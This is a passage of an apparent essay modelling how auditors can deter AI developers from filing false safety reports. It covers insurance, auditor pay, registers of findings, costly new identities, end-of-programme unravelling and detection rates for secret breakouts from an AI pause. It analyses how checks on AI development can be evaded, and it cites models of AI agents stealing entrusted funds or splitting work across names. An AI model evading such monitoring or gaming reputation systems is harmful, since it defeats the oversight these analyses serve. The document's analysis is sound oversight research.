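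The essay's alternative is to require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that trusts a false report may have to pay for the damage, so its own money is at stake when it judges the risk. In the example, making the verifier bear the whole loss instead of a tenth raises the fee needed to buy its silence from about 0.5w to 7.3w.

That is a large improvement if the insurer bears the loss, but it may not, because someone has to prove in court that the developer caused the harm, and a catastrophe could cost far more than any policy covers. Insurers also compete for clients, and one that expects claims to arrive many years later may be tempted to offer easy terms now. Insurance might also make developers less careful, since it pays for damage they would otherwise cover. Defenders of licensed verifiers could reply that an organisation that certifies too readily risks its future business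 because the government can withdraw its licence, though this would work only if the government can recognise a bad audit.

A smaller change would be to keep private auditors but have a public body assign them to developers, who could pay into a common fund. An auditor would then not lose its income by refusing one developer. But it might still want a future job there, or go easy on a company whose products it uses.

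### Rewarding auditors that catch nobody

How the government pays auditors matters even when developers have no say in the choice. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) models 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. Each auditor decides whether to invest in good tools and staff, which lowers its payoff by 1. The government can't tell which auditors have invested, but companies can see whether theirs has before they decide how safe to be.

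A flat payment to every auditor doesn't change their incentives, since bad auditors collect it too. Paying auditors for each unsafe company they catch looks more efficient but can also fail. If companies behave safely whenever they face a good auditor, good auditors catch nobody, earn no reward, and stop investing in quality. Bova and colleagues call these payments Adversarial Incentives and warn that they can prevent a lasting market for audits from forming. This is the verifier's dilemma applied to the auditor's quality rather than to a single check.

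Vigilant Incentives are a proposal to pay auditors unless the government finds evidence that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. In the simplest case, suppose a company is safe under a good auditor and unsafe under a bad one, and the government exposes a share z of the bad auditor's failures. If the reward is R times the extra cost of good auditing, then in units of that cost a good auditor earns R − 1 and a bad one earns (1 − z)R on average. Good auditing is at least as profitable when zR is at least 1, so a government that exposes one failure in four must offer a reward of at least four times the extra cost.

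The good auditor gets this reward for deterring violations, which an ordinary bonus would not reward. But Bova and colleagues note that the government has to keep enough expertise of its own to expose failures. If nobody checks the auditors, z is 0 and no reward is large enough. Bova and colleagues also find that effective auditors can slow down companies when the risks are low, although in their model private auditors balance safety and speed better than direct government regulation does.

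### Refusal by law, contract or code

A verifier that might relent can try to give up the choice. For example, a law could bar a developer from certification after a confirmed lie. The verifier and the developer can't cancel a law between themselves, so it is the most robust protection against private renegotiation. Legislators may still change it under pressure from a large employer.

Legal enforcement also tends to be slow. Suppose a developer can keep filing reports while a court considers its case. If the developer expects to lose, it has no good standing left to protect, so it lies every quarter until the ruling. A wait of only two extra quarters then lowers the value of the threat from 4.75 to 2.9, and the developer does better by lying. Suspending the developer during the case would avoid this, but it would also punish honest developers that are waiting to clear their names.

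A contract can take effect sooner, because the parties can agree in advance what counts as a breach and what follows. But the people who signed it can usually agree to change it. If only the developer and the auditor are parties, the contract just records a threat that both will want to drop. The threat is more credible if outsiders have rights under the contract. For example, customers might be able to cancel their orders after a finding, or an insurer might have to approve any decision to forgive a breach. It is harder to quietly start over when more people must agree and when they would lose more from another lie.

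Code can remove the auditor's discretion almost entirely. In a system like the one Zhao and colleagues designed, a prover whose published fingerprints don't match its saved states fails the check automatically, and persuasion can't change the result. But such a system can only judge facts that a computer can verify, and someone can usually update the software. If the developer and the auditor jointly control updates, they can renegotiate by changing the code.

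False alarms also trigger automatic refusal. If a server failure causes a missing log, a human auditor might notice, but a program that refuses permanently after any missing log would expel the honest developer. Code is therefore best suited to breaches that leave nearly certain proof, such as a mismatched fingerprint. When the evidence needs interpretation, a law or contract can let an independent panel decide whether a breach occurred and still require the verifier to refuse if the panel finds one.

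## Newcomers, new identities and shared records

Even a verifier that always carries out its threat can refuse only on its own behalf, and it can refuse only developers it recognises. Suppose the auditor catches a lie, refuses the developer permanently and tells nobody. The developer can hire another auditor who doesn't know about the lie, and it loses only the quarters it spends searching. A private refusal therefore has the same effect as a suspension that lasts as long as the search. In the running example, a suspension has to last 20 quarters (five years) to deter lying, and few developers would need that long to find another auditor.

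If only some verifiers learn of the finding, the threat weakens just as it does when a single auditor acts on only some of its findings. By the same arithmetic, the verifiers that know of the finding must control at least 63 percent of the developer's future business for the threat to work. The real figure is somewhat higher, because a developer that has already lost most of its business has less reason to be honest with whoever is left.

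Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out in *Sustaining Cooperation* that exclusion works well in small groups whose members can observe each other accurately. A handful of auditors might hear about a finding informally, if their contracts allow them to talk, but a large market needs another way to share findings.

### A judge without police

Medieval merchants had this problem when they traded with strangers from distant towns. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) ask how they could trade honestly when no state could punish a cheat who had left the fair.

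In the first version of the model, every merchant knows how every other has behaved. The next merchant a cheat meets punishes him on the victim's behalf, and anyone who fails to punish a cheat is punished too. If merchants are patient enough, honesty is an equilibrium even if no two of them ever meet twice. If merchants instead know only their own dealings, and nothing they do can affect how later partners treat them, everyone cheats at every opportunity.

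Keeping everyone fully informed would be expensive, so the model adds a judge, the "law merchant", who keeps records but can't force anyone to do anything. Each round has six steps:

1. Before trading, a merchant may pay the judge to find out whether the partner has any unpaid judgments.
2. The two merchants trade, and each learns whether the other cheated.
3. A merchant who consulted the judge in step 1 may now complain, at some cost.
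4. If an honest merchant complains about a partner who cheated, the judge awards damages.
5. The cheat decides whether to pay.
6. If the cheat doesn't pay, the judge records the unpaid judgment permanently.

Merchants refuse to deal honestly with anyone who has an unpaid judgment, so a merchant who cheats will pay the damages as long as they are less than the value of the trade he would otherwise lose. Victims complain because they expect him to pay. Merchants consult the judge because those who don't can't complain later, and their partners know this and cheat them.

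The arrangement works even when its costs are surprisingly high. In the most demanding example, honest trade is still an equilibrium at δ = 0.9, even though cheating earns seven times as much. Consulting the judge in this example costs a third of an honest merchant's profit, a complaint costs three rounds' profit, and half of any payment is lost in the transfer.

A register of AI developers could work in much the same way. In the model, the judge never errs and victims always know when a partner has cheated them, but an auditor might catch only one lie in four. Damages would then have to be at least 3/0.25 = 12 to offset the temptation to lie. They couldn't exceed 19, because above that the developer would rather give up its future business than pay. Auditors might be entitled to compensation for a false report only if they had checked the register before accepting it, which would give them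 a reason to check.

The register would need very little information. Almendares (2025), in *'The Law Merchant,' by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, stresses that merchants need to know only about unpaid judgments, not a complete history of every transaction. Developers that would never publish an audit report might accept a public entry that shows only whether they have an unresolved finding.

Almendares also points out that a cheat can clear its record by paying damages. In the auditing example, this option would make false alarms less wasteful. With e = 0.02, damages of about 13 deter lying and leave an honest developer about as well off as the 52-quarter suspension would. But somebody receives the damages, and the auditor keeps getting honest reports from a developer it would otherwise have refused by mistake.

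A judge whose records can ruin a merchant can also demand bribes. Milgrom and colleagues show that the system can survive some forms of this extortion, though they don't try to cover them all.

Historians dispute whether the Champagne fairs, the model's main inspiration, worked this way. Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, find that public institutions enforced contracts there, and that the fairs rose and fell with the authorities' policies. If they are right, the model's mathematics still holds, but the fairs are not evidence that a private register can work without a government behind it.

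### Punishment that spreads

A community can in principle enforce honesty without a shared record. In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), Michihiro Kandori gave an example in which people cooperate even though each knows only their own experience. Anyone who meets a cheat starts cheating everyone else, so the cheating spreads and eventually reaches the person who started it. People stay honest to avoid setting off this punishment.

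The punishment takes longer to arrive in a larger community. If everyone meets one random partner per round, the number of cheats can at most double each round. Half of a community of 1,000 will be cheating after about eight rounds, and half of a community of a million after about eighteen. At δ = 0.95, a loss eighteen rounds away counts 40 percent as much as the same loss today.

According to Milgrom and colleagues, Kandori considered systems of contagious punishment "brittle", because a minor disturbance can end honest trade. In auditing, one false alarm would be enough to end it. Contagion also requires people to punish partners who did nothing wrong. This is easy in the prisoner's dilemma, where cheating is always profitable in the short run, but an auditor would give up w each time it refused an honest developer.

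Kandori's other main result is more useful for auditing. A community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a reputation, membership or licence, and the community updates the labels systematically. A certificate that a developer loses after a finding is one such label.

Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2019), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Anonymous Random Matching*, proved that sufficiently patient players can reach the same payoffs as if everyone's identity and actions were public, even when each player sees only what the current partner does and never who the partner is.

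In the proof, players alternate long stretches of ordinary play with stretches in which they use their moves as a code. To check on a suspect, one player picks a past round at random and everyone else reports, in code, what they did and saw in that round. Because players always meet in pairs, the combined reports reveal what the suspect did. The suspect can't know which round will be picked, so it has to behave in all of them.

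Deb and colleagues consider this much too complicated to describe how people behave. Their theorem also fixes the population size first and then requires a high enough δ, which must be very close to 1 if the population is very large. At a fixed δ such as 0.95, players in many games need records once the population is large enough. Shared records are therefore most valuable when there are many verifiers and the developers are only moderately patient.

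### Coming back under another name

A register lists names, and a developer may be able to change its name. Suppose an expelled developer can return in the next quarter as a new company at a cost κ, and auditors trust new companies immediately. After a finding its future is worth V − κ instead of 0, so a lie brings in

v + g + (1 − q)δV + qδ(V − κ) = v + g + δV − qδκ.

Honesty brings in v + δV. The threat is therefore worth only qδκ, and honesty is at least as good when

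κ ≥ g/(qδ) = 3/(0.25 × 0.95) ≈ 12.6.

A new identity would have to cost more than three years of honest earnings. If it cost one quarter's earnings, the threat would be worth 0.24 and the developer could lie every quarter, changing its name whenever an auditor caught it. (Above κ = 20 the developer would rather stay out, and the refusal is permanent after all.)

Registering a company costs far less than 12.6 quarters of earnings. Verifiers can make up the difference by treating every newcomer badly, as *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999; journal version 2001) showed. In its model, players meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn 0. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Some players leave after each round and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up any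 name's history, but a player can take a new name for free and then looks like any other newcomer.

If names were fixed, players could keep almost everyone cooperating by defecting for one round against anyone who had just misbehaved. This fails when players can change names freely, because a cheat can return as a newcomer and everyone will cooperate with it. A collective grim trigger, in which any defection makes everyone defect forever, would work if nobody made mistakes, but a single accidental defection or malicious player would end all cooperation.

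In a more robust arrangement, a newcomer cooperates in its first round while an established player usually defects against it. From the next round, the newcomer counts as established. A cheat who takes a new name has to go through the newcomer's round again. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the average payoff is about 0.95 per round, compared with 1 for full cooperation.

Established players will cheat and start again under new identities unless they expect to earn sufficiently more than newcomers. The least wasteful way to create that gap is for established players to take something from newcomers, since someone then benefits from what the newcomers lose. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does significantly better than this in a large population in which players occasionally make mistakes.

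### Five years on probation

Dues are small in that model because a cheat gains only 1 and everyone sees it. In the auditing example a liar gains 3 and the auditor catches one lie in four, so dues have to be much higher. Suppose auditors examine every new developer's reports for 20 quarters but accept none of them, so the newcomer earns nothing. An honest entrant's value on the first day is then

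0.95²⁰ × 20 ≈ 7.2.

An expelled developer that returns under a new name also starts at 7.2, so it loses 12.8 from a finding, just above the 12.6 that deterrence requires. A probation of nineteen quarters would be too short. Auditors can't tell a newcomer from an expelled developer and have to treat both alike, so the probation is as long as the shortest suspension that deters a developer with a fixed name.

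| Detection probability q | Cost of a new identity needed | Shortest unpaid probation | Value to an honest newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 4 quarters | 16.3 |
| 0.50 | 6.3 | 8 quarters | 13.3 |
| 0.25 | 12.6 | 20 quarters | 7.2 |
| 0.20 | 15.8 | 31 quarters | 4.1 |
| 0.10 | 31.6 | none | – |

If auditors caught half of all lies instead of a quarter, an honest newcomer's value would almost double. However, they would have to catch more lies by established developers in particular, because the prospect of starting again as newcomers has to deter those developers from lying.

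Probation also keeps honest companies out. A laboratory that must invest 10 quarters' worth of earnings before its first report would do so for a business worth 20, but not for one worth 7.2. Suspicion also does harm that is harder to measure. Friedman and Resnick describe an online support group for parents of premature babies, whose members felt betrayed by a girl who had been corresponding with them. The group began checking that members really were parents, and the atmosphere put off some genuine newcomers.

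By Friedman and Resnick's reasoning, auditors should collect dues as money instead of making newcomers wait. An auditor could accept the newcomer's reports and take its earnings of 1 per quarter for 20 quarters. The newcomer's value would still be 7.2, but the auditor would receive the earnings the newcomer gave up, and customers could use the system. The newcomer would have very little standing to lose at first, so the auditor would have to check each report before accepting it and stop about three lies in four, as in a single round. An upfront entry fee is simpler, but it may exclude poor entrants and still be too low to deter rich ones.

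Auditors could charge newcomers dues only after someone has misbehaved, because a new company is unlikely to be an expelled one in disguise if no auditor has caught anyone recently. In a large population somebody always misbehaves, so this exemption almost never applies. A market with five developers would have fewer findings, but an expelled developer could wait until the exemption returned. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the shortest suspension that deters misbehavior is 28 quarters, so auditors would have to distrust anyone who entered within 28 quarters of a finding. Even if all five developers were honest, the chance of 28 quarters without a finding would be only 24 percent.

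### Several names at once

A developer may also be able to serve its probation in advance. If probation consists only of filing reports and waiting, the developer can register another company today, keep it ready for five years and switch to it after a finding. The developer earns its usual income in the meantime, so the second company costs little more than the paperwork. It could also buy a small company that already has a clean record.

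Using a second name can substantially increase a contestant's winnings. Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, study contests in which anyone, including an AI agent, can submit improvements to a shared technical problem. They applied one contest's published prize schedule to the record of one of its tracks. The winner of one prize period would have taken both first and second prize by dividing the same work between two names, receiving $9,600 instead of $6,000. This calculation is hypothetical and isn't evidence that anyone did this.

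Their preferred rule pays for each accepted improvement according to the progress it adds, whoever submitted it, so using a second name earns nothing extra. The rule works well when a computer can score each submission exactly, but it is harder to apply when scores are noisy. Likewise, a verifier that can fully check each claim has little use for the claimant's history. Auditors need names and records because they can't check most of what a developer tells them about training.

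Friedman and Resnick propose giving each person a name they cannot replace. A trusted intermediary certifies only one name per person for a given community, and members distrust anyone without a certificate. The person can stay anonymous, which Friedman and Resnick illustrate with a paper version of the method. An applicant writes a new name on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper and signs the outside with their real name. The intermediary checks that this person has not applied before and signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the letter. The applicant now has a certified name that the intermediary has never seen. Encryption can do the same electronically.

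Someone could still obtain another certificate by borrowing a friend's identity, and a company can recruit many people to lend theirs. A register of owners and directors would probably do more than a register of company names to keep companies from returning under new identities.

### Cashing in a good name

A new name also changes how a good record affects incentives. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an AI agent that sells services and can abandon its identity. The agent's reputation has a level, which measures how good its ratings are, and a maturity, which measures how much evidence supports them. An agent with ten perfect ratings may have the same level as one with ten thousand, but its maturity is much lower. Both level and maturity bring in business, and a good rating brings in more when a long record supports it.

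In each period the agent either works honestly for a fee, choosing how much effort to put in, or takes a share of the money customers have entrusted to it and restarts from a worse position. If it restarts under its old name, its level falls but it keeps much of its maturity, whereas if it has to take a new name, it loses nearly all of both.

Cheating is more attractive when the cheat keeps more of its reputation afterward. In the simulations, the agent generally cheated in fewer situations when it had to start again under a new name than when it could keep the old one. A platform that lets a cheat keep its long record and only adds a few bad ratings therefore punishes cheating too lightly.

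A trusted agent has more future income to lose, but it also handles more money that it could steal. Suppose the agent earns a fee of 6 percent on the business it handles and could steal 70 percent of it, re-entry costs 5 percent of the largest volume it could handle, and reputations change so slowly that a new identity earns almost nothing. At a discount factor of 0.90, honest work forever is worth 0.06/0.10 = 60 percent of one period's business. The re-entry cost keeps an agent with little business honest, but an agent that handles more than about 45 percent of the maximum gains more by stealing.

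At a discount factor of 0.95, honest work is worth 120 percent of one period's business, so the same agent never steals, and more reputation makes it more reliable. In this slow-changing case, more reputation increases the agent's temptation to steal when the share it could steal exceeds the discounted value of all its future fees per unit of business.

The auditing example has a similar danger. If a developer's honest earnings and temptation both double, the loss from truly permanent refusal also doubles, so honesty remains the better choice. But suppose the developer can buy a new identity that is trusted immediately, for a fixed price of 13. That price is enough to deter cheating when the temptation is 3, but it would have to be 25.3 when the temptation is 6.

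Gatta and colleagues also find that a higher rating makes an honest agent put in less effort, because further improvement brings in little extra business, while greater maturity makes it put in more. Their model leaves out randomness in the ratings and agents that run several identities at once, so it probably understates how much an operator with many agents could get away with.

### Who can shed a name

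Gatta and colleagues contrast software agents with conventional firms, which face legal liability, contractual penalties and exclusion from platforms that verify who they are. A large frontier developer is an extreme case of a conventional firm. Its staff, data centres, investors and customers are visible, and it could hardly move them to a new company unnoticed. For such a developer, κ is probably close to the value of the whole business, so the earlier figures for permanent refusal apply with little change as long as verifiers share their findings.

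By contrast, a small company that fine-tunes other developers' models may have a few employees, rented computing power and a model that anyone can download, so it could reopen under another name within weeks. It would mainly lose its customers' trust, and that loss is small if customers readily trust newcomers.

Operators of AI agents can change names most easily of all. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, gives each agent a lasting entry in a public registry, to which customers can attach reviews. Gatta and colleagues point out that the entry identifies the agent within the system but not the person or company behind it. The operator can therefore abandon a badly reviewed agent and register another.

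Spin-offs are harder to judge because they have a new name but keep the same people and perhaps the same model. If verifiers ignore the connection, a developer can put a risky project in a subsidiary and close the subsidiary if it is caught filing a false report. If verifiers hold the false report against everyone who worked there, they also punish engineers who left because they objected to it. Verifiers could instead hold it against the people who approved the report and the owners who profited from it, but an auditor would have to identify them before any of them starts a new company.

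Rules that make new names expensive burden small entrants most. A laboratory that pays more for capital might have a δ of 0.93. If it faced 20 quarters of unpaid probation, its business would be worth only 3.3 on the first day, less than half the value to an entrant with δ = 0.95. Requiring a deposit instead of probation can also burden entrants unequally. Friolo, Massacci and colleagues (2022), in *Cryptographic and Financial Fairness*, examined protocols in which several parties compute a result from their private data and each locks up money that it forfeits by quitting early. Honest parties always got their deposits back, but in several protocols some of them had to lock up much more than others or wait longer for its return. Only a wealthy party could comfortably afford to take part in those protocols.

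## Last rounds, likely exit and growing temptation

A famous laboratory can't easily come back under another name, so the threat of permanent refusal should deter it more than it deters a newcomer. But refusal only takes away future business, and an established developer may have little of that left or may have found something worth more than that business.

### A known last round

Suppose the audit programme ends after 40 quarters and both sides know it. In the last quarter, the auditor cannot punish a lie by refusing later reports, so the developer would lie and the auditor refuses the report. In the quarter before, the developer cannot gain a later acceptance by being honest, because the auditor will refuse the last report anyway. It would therefore lie in that quarter too, so the auditor refuses. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier quarter. It is the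 argument behind the chain-store paradox, and it implies that the auditor never accepts a report, however long the programme lasts.

Suppose instead that the auditor ignores this argument and accepts every report until it catches a lie. The developer then does best by being honest until eight quarters remain and lying in every quarter after that. With eight quarters left, the trust it could exploit from the next quarter on is worth 12.62, just below the 12.63 needed to make staying honest worthwhile. An auditor that works this out refuses reports for the last two years. The game then ends two years earlier, and the developer would start lying eight quarters before the new end. Five such steps use up the whole ten-year programme.

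The end of one auditor's contract may not be the last round, because the developer still has something to lose if a successor sees the record and acts on it. Backward induction also requires the final date to be common knowledge, which means that both sides know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from this assumption is enough to make cooperation possible.

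### Two ways to stop the unravelling

Doubt about the other player's type can also stop it. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, let two players, Row and Column, play a known number of rounds without discounting. Two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn 0. A lone defector earns a, which is more than 1, and its victim gets b, which is negative. Column thinks there is a small chance μ that Row can only play tit-for-tat. The argument then runs as follows:

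1. If Row ever does something that a tit-for-tat player would not do, it reveals itself as an ordinary player. Backward induction then gives both players 0 for the rest of the game.
2. With n rounds left, Column can expect at least μn + b by cooperating until Row first defects. Against tit-for-tat it earns n, and against an ordinary Row it suffers b at most once.
3. An ordinary Row that imitates tit-for-tat earns almost as much as Column does, so its expected payoff also grows with n.
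4. By revealing itself, Row earns at most a once and nothing afterwards. While enough rounds remain, it therefore imitates tit-for-tat with certainty.

Both players cooperate while more than (2a − 4b + 2μ)/μ rounds remain. With a = 1.5, b = −1 and a 10 percent chance of tit-for-tat (μ = 0.1), this threshold is 72 rounds, whether the game lasts 100 rounds or 10,000. Kreps and colleagues note that their bounds are loose, so cooperation may last until much closer to the end.

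The result holds even if Column knows that Row is an ordinary player, as long as Row isn't sure that Column knows. Row keeps imitating tit-for-tat to try to deceive Column, and Column pretends to be deceived because it benefits too. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the model in the laboratory and found that it appears to predict behaviour well.

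In the auditing game, the auditor may be unsure whether the developer is strategic. Suppose 95 percent of developers are committed to honesty. At ten-to-one stakes, the auditor then accepts reports to the end, because the chance of a lie stays below about 9 percent, the most the auditor will tolerate. Strategic developers are honest until the last two years and then lie. The auditor knows this, but it would lose more by refusing the honest developers than by accepting the lies. If it catches a lie, it knows that this developer is strategic, and by backward induction it then has a reason to refuse.

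The other classic solution requires a round with more than one equilibrium. When every player prefers one equilibrium to another, they can plan to finish with the better one if nobody has cheated and the worse one otherwise. Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved that under weak conditions, equilibria of a long enough game can come close to any feasible average payoffs that give each player at least their minmax payoff. In a later synthesis, *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, Benoît and Krishna (1998) argue that the length of the game matters less than whether its final phase contains a severe enough threat.

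The auditing game has no such threat, because both sides get 0 in every one-round equilibrium. But suppose that after the last report, the developer and the auditor each decide whether to sign a closing certificate that is valid only with both signatures. The certificate would help the developer sell its systems and the auditor find clients. Both signing is an equilibrium, and so is neither signing, since one signature alone has no effect. If they sign only when the record is clean, the certificate deters a lie in the last quarter as long as it is worth at least 12.6 quarters of honest earnings to the developer.

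After a lie, however, both sides would still gain by signing. Benoit and Krishna (1993) acknowledge in *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games* that equilibria of finite games may be vulnerable to such renegotiation.

A recent alternative limits what players can plan. In *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026), a player follows grim trigger with the same probability at every point in the game, so it can't treat the last round differently. With T, R and P defined as in the contracts between AI agents, full cooperation over H rounds is an equilibrium of this kind when

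(H − 1)(R − P) ≥ 2(T − R).

If detection is certain and the developer's payoffs are 4, 1 and 0, seven rounds are enough. But a company that knows when its audits end would probably still treat the last one differently.

### Lying until caught

Fines can deter a lie in the last round because they don't depend on future business. *Eliciting Truthful Reports with Partial Signals in Repeated Games* (Wu, Khodabakhsh and colleagues, 2021) studies households with solar panels that report how much electricity they use. The utility's meter shows only consumption minus solar production. In the simplest version, the household always uses the same amount D. The meter shows D with probability p and zero otherwise, and the household can't report less than the meter shows. It pays for the amount it reports, plus a penalty of r times any change from its previous report.

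A household that reports zero every time looks consistent until the meter shows D. Its report then has to jump, and it pays rD. It can go back to lying whenever the meter allows, be honest from then on, or avoid the problem by being honest from the start. Wu and colleagues prove that honesty to the end is best in a game of T rounds when

r ≥ (1 − (1 − p)^T)/(p − p(1 − p)^(T−1)).

Suppose there are two rounds, p = 0.25, and the meter shows zero in the first. A lie saves the household D now and another D in the next round with probability 0.75, for an average of 1.75D. With probability 0.25 the meter exposes the lie and the household pays rD, so r must be at least 7 to deter lying. The minimum falls to 4.7 with four rounds and 4.2 with eight, and it approaches 1/p = 4 as the game gets longer, because a household that keeps lying becomes almost certain to be exposed before the end.

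An honest household might still consider reporting zero in the final round. Doing so would save it D, but it would immediately pay rD, so any r above 1 prevents this.

A regulator could treat reports of computing power in a similar way if it could fully meter a data centre in one quarter out of four. However, the mechanism assumes that the true amount stays roughly constant, so a developer whose use really rises and falls would pay penalties for honest reports. *Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) instead has players build up deposits during the game, so that they have something to lose in the last round.

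### When the developer may not survive

Few companies know in advance which quarter will be their last, but many have reason to think it could come soon. The example's δ of 0.95 combines a discount of 0.99 for ordinary impatience with a 96 percent chance of surviving each quarter. The table holds the discount at 0.99 and varies the chance of survival.

| Chance of surviving each quarter | Chance of exit within a year | δ | Value of the threat (needs 3) | Detection probability needed |
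|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4% | 0.980 | 12.3 | 0.06 |
| 96% | 15% | 0.950 | 4.8 | 0.16 |
| 94% | 22% | 0.931 | 3.4 | 0.22 |
| 93% | 25% | 0.921 | 2.9 | 0.26 |
| 90% | 34% | 0.891 | 2.0 | 0.37 |
| 80% | 59% | 0.792 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

With q = 0.25, the threat stops working when the chance of exit reaches about one in four per year. An auditor could raise q by checking more reports when it sees signs of financial trouble, but if it spots only half the lies in the reports it checks, q can't exceed 0.5.

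Bankruptcy can be more dangerous than the table suggests, because honesty may lower the company's chance of survival. Suppose a developer has to report a failed test just before a funding round. If it lies, it has the usual 96 percent chance of reaching the next quarter, and if it survives and escapes detection, good standing is again worth 20. Lying is worth about 18.3. If telling the truth cuts its chance of survival to 80 percent, honesty is worth only 16.8. The developer lies even though it has a valuable future, because honesty also puts that future at risk. With these figures, lying is worth more than honesty whenever the truth would lower the chance of survival below about 87 percent.

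An acquisition counts as an exit only if the owners stop benefiting from the company's good record. Suppose they expect to sell next quarter for a price of 20. If a finding would reach the buyer in time to stop the sale, a lie costs the owners about 5 on average, and they prefer honesty. If findings arrive only after the owners are paid, they lose nothing by lying.

Managers often leave before the company does. A manager might receive a fixed share of the company's earnings, including its gains from lying, and stay for two years on average. Her 12.5 percent chance of leaving each quarter lowers her δ from 0.95 to 0.83. The threat of refusal is worth 4.75 to the company but only about 1.2 to her, in the same units. She would have to expect to stay for nearly nine years for refusal alone to deter her. Requiring her to keep shares after she leaves would help, because their value would still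 depend on the company's standing.

### A temptation that grows

Now suppose the developer is sure to survive as long as before, but g rises by 5 percent a quarter from 3 while v stays at 1. This might happen if skipping safety work saves a developer more time as competition intensifies, while customers pay no more for an audited model. The threat is still worth 4.75. The temptation reaches 4.65 after nine quarters and 4.89 after ten, so the threat no longer outweighs it from the tenth quarter on.

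If both sides foresee this, the auditor will refuse everything from the tenth quarter on. The developer would then lie in the ninth quarter, because it would have no future acceptance to protect, so the auditor would refuse in that quarter too. By backward induction, the auditor refuses in every earlier quarter, including today, even though today's temptation is only 3. A little doubt about whether the temptation will keep growing doesn't help much. To stay honest in the ninth quarter, the developer would have to be 98 percent sure that its good standing would keep its full value.

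If only the developer foresees the growth, the auditor may notice nothing for a long time. If the auditor accepts until it catches a lie, the developer would stay honest past the tenth quarter and keep its record clean for a bigger gain later, because the temptation grows almost as fast as the developer discounts it. With these figures, it does best to wait about 17 years, until the temptation is around 83.

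Declining patience can have the same effect as growing temptation. In an example from Benoît and Krishna, two players can earn 2 each per round by cooperating, and the chance of another round falls slowly towards one half without reaching it. Near that limit, a defector gives up future payoffs worth about 2. If defecting gains a player 3, cooperation is impossible from the first round, however slowly the chance falls. If it gains 2, sufficiently patient players can cooperate despite the same decline.

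Growth in honest earnings, v, prevents the failure. If v also rises by 5 percent a quarter, the threat is always worth at least 4.75 times current earnings, while the temptation, g, stays at 3 times current earnings. Expected further growth strengthens the threat by raising future earnings. A verifier should therefore watch the ratio of g to v rather than g alone.

A temporary rise in temptation is much less harmful. If the temptation will jump to 6 for one launch quarter and then return to 3, the auditor can refuse in that quarter and resume afterwards. The developer loses one quarter's earnings, which lowers the threat just before the launch from 4.75 to 4.51, still well above the temptation of 3.

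Cartels have a similar problem during booms. Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, find that a member's temptation to undercut the others is often greater when demand is high. The cartel's best option at such times is to lower its own prices and profits, so that cheating gains less. When a launch makes lying unusually profitable, an auditor could likewise reduce the gain by accepting the developer's reports only for a limited release.

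### A lead that makes acceptance unnecessary

A developer can also create its own last round. Suppose it could secretly break an agreed limit on training and build a system so valuable that the developer would no longer need anyone's acceptance. The threat of refusal deters this only if the auditor finds the breach before the system is ready.

Slower breaches are easier to deter because the auditor has more chances to find them. With a 25 percent chance of a finding each quarter, the breach succeeds with probability 0.75 if it takes one quarter and 0.32 if it takes four. Good standing is worth 20. Ignoring earnings in the meantime, the developer breaks the limit if success is worth more than about 27 for a one-quarter breach or 63 for a four-quarter breach.

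In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models this problem between two countries that agree to pause frontier AI research. One country is six months ahead. If the other secretly resumes work, it needs 12 months to catch up. This is longer than the lead because most of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and fewer of these remain to be learned as the gap closes. The leader therefore has 12 months to find the breach and restart its own research.

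Each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country whose secret advance goes unanswered gets 3.2, and its rival gets 0.6. If inspectors find a secret programme at an average rate of m per month, the chance that they miss it throughout a window of w months is e^(−mw). A country complies when

2.5 ≥ 1.0(1 − e^(−mw)) + 3.2e^(−mw), or mw ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) ≈ 0.383.

For a 12-month window, m has to be at least 0.0319. At that minimum, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a secret programme, and 68 percent of breakouts would succeed before inspectors found them.

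Deterrence works at such a low rate because a successful breakout gains only 0.7 over compliance, while a failed one loses 1.5. A 32 percent chance of the loss therefore balances a 68 percent chance of the gain. This threshold depends heavily on the assumed payoffs. If an unanswered breakout were worth 10 instead of 3.2, inspectors would have to catch 83 percent of breakouts in time. A country may also want more protection than deterrence requires, in case its rival miscalculates. To keep the chance of a successful breakout to 10 percent, inspectors would need six times the original rate.

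Monitoring at rate m reduces each country's payoff by 27m, and the agreement is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept a rate above about 0.056. At that rate, the window has to be at least 6.9 months. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the later a secret programme starts, the less time it needs to catch up.

| Months into the pause | Window in months | Findings per month needed | Can the agreement hold? |
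|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | no |

The agreement stops being worth its cost after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would let it last up to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost would prevent it from starting. If the leader needed two months to restart its research, the agreement would end eight months sooner. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would be possible at the original cost of monitoring.

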